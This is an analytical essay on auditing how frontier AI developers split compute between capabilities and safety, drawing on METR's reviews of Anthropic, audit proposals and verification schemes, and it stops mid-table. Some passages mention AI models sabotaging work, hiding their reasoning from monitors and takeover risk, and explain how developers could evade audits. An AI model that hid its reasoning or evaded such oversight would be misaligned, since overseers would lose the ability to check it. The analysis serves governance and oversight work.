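METR had reviewed confidential material from Anthropic before any METR staff got company laptops. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the previous model. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between models.

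Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It grows sixfold if a company triples its training FLOP and doubles the efficiency of its methods, or if it uses six times the FLOP with no better methods. METR therefore could not have worked out Anthropic's total compute from the ratio it saw, which combined hardware with research progress.

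METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the figure and received some details of the method, but it could not directly verify the result. It agreed that Anthropic should keep the estimate secret, but told readers that it had not confirmed the estimate. It also told them that the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that affected its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's public report mentioned that the company had shared such an estimate.

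METR judged the redactions by four tests: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It applied the same tests in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR noticed that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm, but said the redacted material had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

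METR also reworded a point in its review to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It said the omitted detail did not support any major conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The October agreement appears to meet that aim.

Access to unpublished details helped METR correct the reported result of an Anthropic staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR said it would be more accurate to report 15 negative answers, some given after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

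In the earlier Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR privately that its scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Employees had then done a basic check of the missing tasks. METR learned of both problems because Anthropic answered its questions honestly, so neither case shows that METR would have caught a company that lied.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR gave each company a private report and let it decide which of its non-public evidence could be published. In the public version, METR states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful to readers, but it covers only METR's conclusions about risk, which might not change even if a company's headcount figure were wrong by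 half.

METR's recommendations have moved closer to asking for resource totals. In the review that corrected the survey, it advised Anthropic to report evidence such as its spending on various inputs to AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed tracking the capital share of AI research spending and how researchers use their time. Capital would include compute, so anyone checking the share would need to see both the compute budget and the wage bill.

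### Confirming a figure without printing it

Suppose a developer declares that it used 800 million H100-equivalent hours in a quarter, 100 million of them for safety. Its declared safety share is 12.5%. A reviewer who had seen the records could publish any of these statements:

| Statement | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work used at least 10% of compute | The developer met a 10% target | Whether it only just met the target |
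| Safety work used between 10% and 15% | The rough size of the share | The exact share and both totals |
| The declared totals match the records to within 5% | The developer did not invent the totals | How large they are |

If the developer had left out 300 million chip-hours on rented machines, its true safety share would be 9.1% (100/1,100). The first two statements would be false, but the third would still be true because the declared totals would match the incomplete records. A reviewer who publishes a statement of the third kind should therefore say whether anyone looked for compute outside those records.

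How much a statement reveals also depends on who sets the threshold. If a law or an earlier promise fixes it at 10%, the answer reveals little beyond whether the developer met it. But if a developer chooses the threshold after seeing the result and announces that it spent "at least 12%", rivals will guess that the true figure is only slightly higher.

Answering a series of yes-or-no questions can reveal a total almost as well as stating it. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 spans about 880,000 H100-equivalents. If a reviewer said whether the fleet was above the midpoint, then did the same for each remaining half, five answers would narrow the range to about 27,000. Reviewers can avoid this by using a few fixed thresholds and refusing further questions about the same period.

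Readers can also combine a percentage range with published accounts to estimate a dollar amount. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a reviewer had said that 5% to 10% of that amount went to safety, readers could have calculated that safety compute cost about $300 million to $590 million. Anthropic might be willing to reveal that much, but it should do this calculation before agreeing to the reviewer's statement.

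### Restricted audit reports and court orders

Accountants already write separate reports for restricted readers and the public. In the United States, a cloud company can hire an accounting firm to examine its security controls and, optionally, those over matters such as confidentiality and processing accuracy. The detailed result is a SOC 2 report, which describes the company's systems and, in its fuller Type 2 form, lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Only the company and readers who know enough to interpret it, such as customers and regulators, may use it. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects and gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests, so the company can publish it.

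A compute audit could divide its findings in the same way. A regulator would get the chip-hours for each site and project, along with every error the auditor found, and the public would get one page with the auditor's conclusion.

SOC reports alone would not be enough, because they cover controls rather than totals. An auditor might confirm that a developer logs every job and prevents researchers from changing project labels without approval. This would make the developer's total more believable, but the auditor would not have added up the hours. The examination also covers only the systems within its agreed scope, so a developer could have excellent controls on its main clusters and leave out a rented one.

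Courts have to deal with secret figures when rival companies sue each other. A US federal judge can issue a protective order, which lets a company hand over trade secrets on condition that the recipients do not spread them. The strictest kind, often called "attorneys' eyes only", normally lets the other side's outside lawyers, approved experts and the court see the secrets, but not the rival company's managers. The company that owns the secrets can object to an expert who also works for a competitor.

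This arrangement gives the doubting side more power than embedded evaluation does. That side chooses its own expert, and it can question employees under oath and demand billing records directly from a cloud supplier. If a shareholder sued a developer for overstating its safety compute, those records could show that it used less than it claimed. The court could then announce whether the claim was false while keeping the chip-hours under seal. But someone must first have grounds for a lawsuit in which the figure is relevant, and most doubts about a company's compute would never lead to one.

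Confidential information can leak even from this small group. During a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia in a report that Samsung employees could open. A judge ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million towards Apple's and Nokia's costs. The penalty probably encouraged other firms to be more careful, but it could not undo the disclosure.

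### Rules on outside audits

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points, including internal controls, independent assessment and a board committee to review progress. The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. Duball mentions no compute or staffing totals. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

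Officials may want more than that. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and take action, MeriTalk reported. He was talking about security audits, so these too would cover compute only if officials expanded their scope.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. These apparently concern how developers manage catastrophic risk, with no separate duty to check compute or staff totals. An audit could still involve a total indirectly. If a developer's safety plan said that 10% of its compute would go to safety, an auditor checking whether the developer followed the plan would have to examine that share.

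California's AB 1405 provides for the state's register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It could help a developer's critics find out who had approved a figure, but it does not appear to require anyone to audit compute or staffing totals. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It apparently did not require compute or staffing totals either, although a certifying body could perhaps have asked for them under its own standards.

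### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Evaluators differ in their financial ties to developers. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need developers' fees to survive, but its work depends on developers continuing to give it access.

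Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. This is a strong objection. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but accountants work under professional rules and can lose their licences. AI evaluators have no equivalent yet.

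Developers also choose their evaluators, and their worries about leaks affect how those evaluators work. Reuters reported that measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare developers. One company might count chip-hours as safety work when another would count them as research, and a reviewer who had seen only one company's records would not notice the difference.

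The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public material to information kept within a small internal group. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, but believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer holding several developers' compute totals would be a much more attractive target.

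The number of reviewers is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a review of everything Anthropic does, but checking a compute total is a narrower task. Six people could make good progress on it if they had the invoices and job logs and did little else.

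OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October raised doubts about whether staff can safely help outside reviewers. A spokesperson said the company fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

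The three employees OpenAI fired had all worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thezvi reported, and they later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The dismissals are hard to judge without knowing exactly what the employees shared. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, an employee who knew of a cluster missing from the compute total would be more hesitant to mention it to an evaluator.

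### What employees can add

Employees may know about things the records leave out. An engineer might have set up a cluster that isn't on any list, and a researcher will know whether a "safety" project was really ordinary product work.

In its 2025 review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers to METR's questions. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person and had found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very weak evidence of consistency, but the method is sound because employees who have not read the official answers cannot simply repeat them.

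Follow-up questions from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might have taught the model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. A developer could make a similar honest mistake about compute if, for instance, its finance department did not know that a research team had rented extra chips.

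The choice of interviewees strongly affects whether a reviewer learns of undeclared compute. Suppose that 50 of a developer's 5,000 employees know about an undeclared cluster. If the reviewer interviews 30 employees chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one who knows is about 26%. If 40 of those 50 work in a 200-person infrastructure team, and the reviewer instead picks 30 people at random from that team, the chance is more than 99%. Someone still has to mention the cluster, so the reviewer should ask directly about rented machines and promise not to reveal who answered.

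Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an engineer mentioned an unlisted cluster, Apollo would need an invoice or a log to publish this without OpenAI's confirmation, and OpenAI controls Apollo's access to both.

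An employee whose concerns are not resolved inside the company can report them to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Leaving a cluster out of the compute total would not necessarily count as either. Employees of a company that sells shares can also report suspected fraud to the SEC, which pays rewards of 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A false figure for the proportion of resources devoted to safety would qualify only if it broke securities law.

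METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblower had complained about the 2025 report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of failures to follow its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a total is complete, especially if few people at the company know the total or staff fear for their jobs. A single complaint supported by an invoice would be much stronger evidence that the total left something out.

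## A proposal to audit how developers divide their compute

Embedded evaluators could check how a developer divides its compute if the developer kept suitable records and let the evaluators audit them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) called on the leading developers to report regularly how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the procedure in detail.

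All three writers publish with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They want companies to slow down by moving compute from making models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers.

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs a reliable account of how companies use their compute. For example, a government might allow a company to use only models at least nine months old in its research. An auditor would then have to confirm that none of the company's chips was running a newer model for its researchers, even though the rule does not mention compute. The argument is persuasive for rules about work inside a company but weaker for rules about releasing models, because anyone can see when a model goes on sale.

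The proposal is a first draft, and Lifland rates his confidence as medium. In a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) said that they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they were not very confident in any given detail.

### Logging the work and converting it to one unit

Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. Every entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the period, along with details that depend on the type of work:

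| Type of work | Person or account responsible | Other main details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's account | Model, number of tokens, text of the exchange, whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Running models for the company's own staff | Internal account | The same details, and any AI research jobs that the model launched |
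| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, text of the exchange, and the work being monitored |

The company would leave out the text where it has promised a customer not to retain it.

The log links related jobs because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 50 experiments, the log should connect all 50 to the original request so that an auditor could judge them as one project.

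In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one training job takes 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The company would convert these into H100-equivalent hours before adding them to the rest. If each GB200 counted as 2.5 H100s, the job would count as 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The conversion rate can change the split as well as the total. Suppose a company uses 60 million GB200 hours for research and 40 million H100 hours for customers. Research takes 79% of the compute if a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, but 75% if it counts as two. Both rates could be defensible, because a chip's advantage depends on the task. Training relies heavily on arithmetic speed, while memory speed often matters more when a model is writing answers. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

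### Classifying the work and estimating idle chips

The company would next divide its work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities", using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it improves what models can do in any way, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training better models, generating and filtering data, experimenting with algorithms, and running models to support any of this work. Casper and colleagues made a similar distinction.

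Dean and Larsen admit there are many edge cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use compute from the non-capabilities category to make large gains in capabilities.

Idle chips include spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. They produce no log entries, so the company has to estimate their hours by subtracting the logged hours from the total available. A fleet of 100,000 H100s supplies 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the remaining 2.4 million, or about 7%, were apparently idle. But this method would also count chips as idle if their work was missing from the log. An auditor would need other evidence, such as electricity use, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

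Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. Larsen and Dean give a second split for the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
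| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The capabilities total is 66% rather than 64% because some customer use also improves models. When a customer asks a model to fix a program, the company can earn money from the answer and later train a new model on the exchange. The proposal counts this compute under capabilities. It describes the 2% as a subset of customer use, so customers account for 21% of compute in the first split. The 1% in the second split is the difference between the proposal's 20% total and the 19% for research.

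Tom's Hardware attributed at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill to training, research and internal use. The example's 66% matches that figure by coincidence, and the two measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of spending and includes its safety research, whereas the invented company would report safety research separately if it had no effect on capabilities.

### What the company would publish

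Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report on the compute split every two weeks. It would explain how the company calculated the figures and how the auditor checked them. It would also list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate and describe about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random.

Dean and Larsen want the company to publish this somewhere that a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. Executives might still lie, or employees might conceal work from them. The company might also satisfy the measure without slowing down. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that the company explicitly deny specific practices in each report, such as getting capabilities work done on other companies' compute. They expect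 a chief executive who had to sign such a denial to order a thorough internal check first.

The framework required by California's SB 53 may be a poor place to start an audit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own. If a company did the same with compute, the split in its legal filing might differ from the one its managers used to plan research.

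Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification, and says the essential part is "VCA", without the D for disclosures. If an auditor sees the split and reports a breach to a regulator, the regulator can enforce a limit without publishing any figures.

Rivals would lose the most if only the auditor saw the split. Larsen and Dean hope that a company able to prove it is slowing down will encourage others to follow, but a rival is unlikely to slow down because of a report it can't read. As with other confidential reports, fewer people could spot mistakes. Without the project descriptions, safety researchers elsewhere could not object that a project was wrongly labelled as safety work.

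Companies still have some reason to resist publishing these percentages. The percentages do not reveal a company's total compute, but rivals could infer changes of plan from how they shift over time. If capabilities research rose from 50% to 70% of a company's compute within two weeks, rivals would guess that it had begun training a large new model. To avoid this, an auditor could keep the percentages private and publish the project descriptions, redacted where necessary, and whether the company stayed under its limit.

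### How large a sample has to be

A large developer may run far more jobs in two weeks than an auditor could read about, so Dean and Larsen propose drawing projects at random, weighted by compute. A project that uses 5% of the compute would have a 5% chance of being picked on each draw. Financial auditors often choose invoices this way, weighted by value.

Weighting the draws by compute makes an auditor much more likely to find a mislabelled project that uses a lot of it. Suppose a company labels 1,000 projects as non-capabilities, and the only mislabelled one uses 5% of their combined compute. An auditor who makes 30 random draws has about a 3% chance of choosing that project if every project is equally likely to be drawn, and a 79% chance if the draws are in proportion to compute.

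To work this out, let f be the misclassified share of the compute in the group the auditor is sampling. Each draw has a probability of 1 − f of landing on correctly classified work. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n of them do so is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one misclassified item is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5% and 30 draws, this is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Smaller errors are much harder to find:

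| Misclassified share of sampled compute | Chance of meeting it in 30 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

If an auditor finds nothing wrong in 30 draws, the auditor can say at 95% confidence only that the misclassified share of the sampled group is below about 9.5%. In the second split above, non-capabilities research takes 11% of the company's compute, and 9.5% of that is about one percentage point of the total. A clean sample from this group would therefore support the claim that its mislabelled projects add no more than about one point to the 20% for capabilities.

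The same 30 draws would be less likely to catch a misclassified percentage point in a larger category. Customer use takes 51% of compute in the second split, so a misclassified point would be about 2% of that category, and 30 draws would have only a 45% chance of finding any of it. The auditor should therefore sample each category separately and draw more items from the largest.

Repeated reports also help. If 1% of the work is misclassified in every fortnight, ten reports with 30 new draws each give a 95% chance of sampling some of it. By then the company would have been misreporting for up to 20 weeks. That delay may be acceptable for a research budget but would be far too slow for a dangerous training run.

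These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every misclassified project in the sample. If they spot only half, the 79% falls to 53%. The auditor also has to draw the sample, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell whether it was random.

### Compute missing from the log and the 6% claim

Auditors who sample a log or a list of declared chips cannot find what the company left out of it. Lifland therefore divides verification into two tasks: confirming the claimed split of the compute that auditors can see, and checking that there is no other compute.

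For the second job, an auditor could start by comparing the hours on cloud invoices with the hours in the log. Physical and cryptographic checks could add evidence, but the technical tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert.

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown. A company gains little from a false report if it only has to describe its compute, but under a limit on capabilities research, a false report could gain it months of progress. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

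Their summary of the claim gives no calculation and no denominator for the error, and the denominator matters a great deal. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on capabilities compute. If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure, a company reporting 15% might be using 15.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it is six percentage points of all compute, the true share might be 21%, which would exceed the cap by two-fifths.

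In either case the 6% is an estimate the authors reached by argument, not an error rate from a trial. It depends on how well they anticipated the ways a company might cheat, and on how much compute auditors would miss. It should not be treated as a margin of error for an actual audit.

### The line between safety and capabilities

The AI Futures Project had itself predicted in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that a regulator would find it very difficult to classify research by aim, because the company knows more about its research and most projects will probably mix the two aims.

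The proposal would avoid most of the work of classifying compute by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the 25% to improve its models, but it would pay for the work and share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published everything.

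Requiring publication would also discourage some useful safety research. A researcher testing a safeguard on the company's newest model may need its secret code, which the company would not want to publish. AI Futures Project suggested allowing redactions case by case and starting with a minimum of 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies put all of it into capabilities.

Dean and Larsen instead put mixed research under capabilities. This makes it harder to disguise capabilities work as safety research, but a company close to its cap would have a reason to cancel safety research that also makes models more useful. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a project has "any" effect on capabilities, and a clever researcher could probably find one in almost any project.

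Auditors could show the disagreement by reporting a range. If 18% of compute is clearly for capabilities and another 5% is disputed, the share is between 18% and 23%. A company with a 25% cap has complied either way, and nobody needs to settle the disputed cases. If the cap were 20%, the auditor would have to explain which disputed projects determined the result.

### Customer privacy and the cost of auditing

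A complete log of customer use would contain a vast number of private conversations. The proposal would reduce that number by leaving out the text for customers with no-retention agreements. For those customers, the auditor would still see the account, the model and the number of tokens, which is enough to estimate the compute but not to establish what the customer was doing. Not knowing this matters more if customers use half of all compute, as in the second split.

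Billing records could fill part of the gap. Customers normally pay by the token or by subscription, so an auditor could look for large amounts of customer use with no matching payment. This would not require reading anyone's messages. For conversations that the company keeps, AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because the company can erase their memories afterwards. It warns that more direct methods, such as monitoring a data centre's network traffic, might expose customers' data unless further protections are added.

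Reviewers' time would account for much of the audit's cost. If it takes one person a day to understand a project, reviewing 30 projects every two weeks would occupy three people, and reviewing 299 would occupy 30. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If they did nothing else, they could review 60 projects every two weeks, just enough for a 95% chance of finding a 5% error, but they would need help to look for compute missing from the log.

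Developers already record some of the information needed for the log. OpenAI, for example, has published figures for how much its researchers spend on AI agents. Labeling every job with its purpose would take more work, and researchers would probably resent it, but the expense is modest for companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on chips.

Using less compute for research would cost a company far more than the audit would. In the example, the company moves most of the freed compute to customers, whose share, including use that feeds into training, rises from 21% to 52%. It could earn more in the short term if there is enough demand at current prices, but if its rivals did not slow down, it would be selling an older model than theirs. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back alone can lose customers, investors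 and its best researchers.

### Whether slowing down is a good idea

The case for the audit is strongest for people who already think AI is moving too fast. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to stop later if necessary. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

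The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives more weight to what a slowdown would sacrifice, including economic growth and new cures for disease, and supports action only above its proposed threshold for severe risk. Fist and colleagues, writing for IFP, also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A compute audit is less open to such misuse than broader judgements of risk. AI Futures Project argues that a compute limit applies equally to all the leading companies, so a government would find it harder to use against one it disliked.

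According to *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier. An auditor could verify a split of compute without measuring how capable the models are. But a government that wanted to know whether its limit was slowing progress would also have to measure capabilities, however imperfectly.

Many critics fear that limits on compute would let China overtake the United States. AI Futures Project estimated that if American developers stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, because it now learns so much from American models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated that China was six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work so closely. Limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate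 it. Both estimates are rough, and AI Futures Project has a policy to defend.

The benefit is also uncertain. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

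A percentage cap also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If the invented company cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15%, that research would lose more than three-quarters of its compute. But if the company's fleet then tripled every year, the research would have two-thirds of its original compute after one year and twice the original after two. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the cap or set it in chip-hours. Auditors would then need to verify the company's total compute as well as the split.

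Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than reallocate their compute. Lifland and Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026, under the usernames elifland and romeo) that caps on AI R&D compute are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. They thought the two options were close enough that advocates should push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

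### Company responses

No developer appears to have adopted or piloted the disclosures by early December 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI around the start of that month. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", thezvi reported, but supported independent audits of companies' risk reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the essay's main new idea as a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, and reported that a 14-day version was already running inside Anthropic. The speed limit may eventually require evidence about compute, but it is not a disclosure of how the company divides its compute.

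According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI shared figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed them as a different way to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it could show that models are improving but not how much compute went into improving them.

In August, AI Futures Project recommended trying out verification before anyone enforces a limit. A company could deliberately mislabel 50 projects in an old log, leave out one cluster, and let an auditor practise on the log. The number of mislabelled projects the auditor found, and whether it found the missing cluster, would give a measured error rate to compare with the 6% estimate.

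## Checks built on chips, network records and cryptography

Dean and Larsen's audit starts from a log that the company writes. A company under a strict limit would have good reason to falsify that log, and a foreign auditor might use it to steal secrets. For this situation, researchers have designed checks that use devices to record what the chips do and cryptography to keep the records private. Many of the parts exist, but nobody appears to have run a complete system in a working AI data centre.

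### Fixing the record in advance

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed much of the basic method. AI chips would copy the model weights in their memory at random moments and keep a hash of each copy. A hash is a short code that anyone with the data can calculate, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. A developer that hands over a hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, is therefore tied to a record without having revealed it.

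The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors who found a hash on a chip would ask for the matching transcript. Computers that both sides trusted would rerun short segments of the training to check whether they produced the saved weights. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier scheme of this kind with fake transcripts, and Shavit left a reliable defence as an open problem.

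Large training runs use thousands of chips, so inspectors need to check only a small sample. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit calculated that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run that used twice the limit. For a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 60 would be enough.

Shavit's method depends on software built into the chips, and many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* instead proposes recording the data that enters and leaves groups of chips. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the working paper as a draft for experts to correct. The design is for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, in which a government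 and its companies might cheat together.

### From network tap to verdict

Inspectors would fit network taps to the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. A tap copies the traffic, hashes it in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic in its own data centre, along with a list of what each batch contains, such as the answer to a customer's question.

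Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must enter the matching records into a secure facility on the same site, where computers check that the records produce those hashes. The computers then rerun the model on the same inputs and compare the results with the recorded ones. If the results match, the computers check that the work followed the agreed rules, for example that the developer used an approved model. The verifier receives only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on, which might be just the list of hashes that passed.

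The developer hands over the hashes before it knows which records the verifier will check, so it can't prepare honest records for those alone. By the formula used for sampling projects, a verifier that checks 300 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% of the records are false.

If the developer can't produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed the check. A mismatch when the job is rerun is harder to interpret, because the developer might have lied about the job or a machine might have made an error. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheating developer could blame every mismatch on a fault, or an honest mistake could wreck the agreement.

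Rerunning a job exactly is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of the arithmetic can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The developer has to record details that affect this order, including the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has used such details to reproduce a small model's calculations exactly, but the software is a slow prototype.

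Neither side would trust a computer supplied by the other, so the secure facility would hold at least three sets of computers. Each side would trust one set, and a third party would trust another. The facility would release an answer only if all the sets produced the same one. Each side could pass the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips that it doesn't fully trust, without giving those chips the result the developer had recorded, so that a tampered chip could not pass the test by copying it.

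### Accounting for the remaining chip-hours

Random challenges test only the work that appears in the records. A developer might still run a secret job and get the results past the taps, perhaps by radio or through faint signals in the power cables. Cankaya thinks inspectors could keep such channels below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model with 500 billion one-byte weights would take about 127 years. But the same channel could carry roughly 30 tokens of text a second, enough to use a secret model for some purposes.

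The verifier therefore also needs to know whether there was enough chip time left over for a secret job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The verifier adds up the chip-hours it can explain, subtracts them from the total available, and works out whether enough remain for a violation.

A site with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier confirms how the developer used 66 million of them and finds that chips were idle for another 3 million, 3 million remain unexplained. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, those hours could supply about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer could not have hidden a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that month. But if 3 million hours went unexplained in each of three months, the developer could have spread a run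 of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP across them.

The result depends heavily on the verifier's assumptions:

| Assumption | Largest hidden run in one month | Largest hidden run over three months |
|---|---|---|
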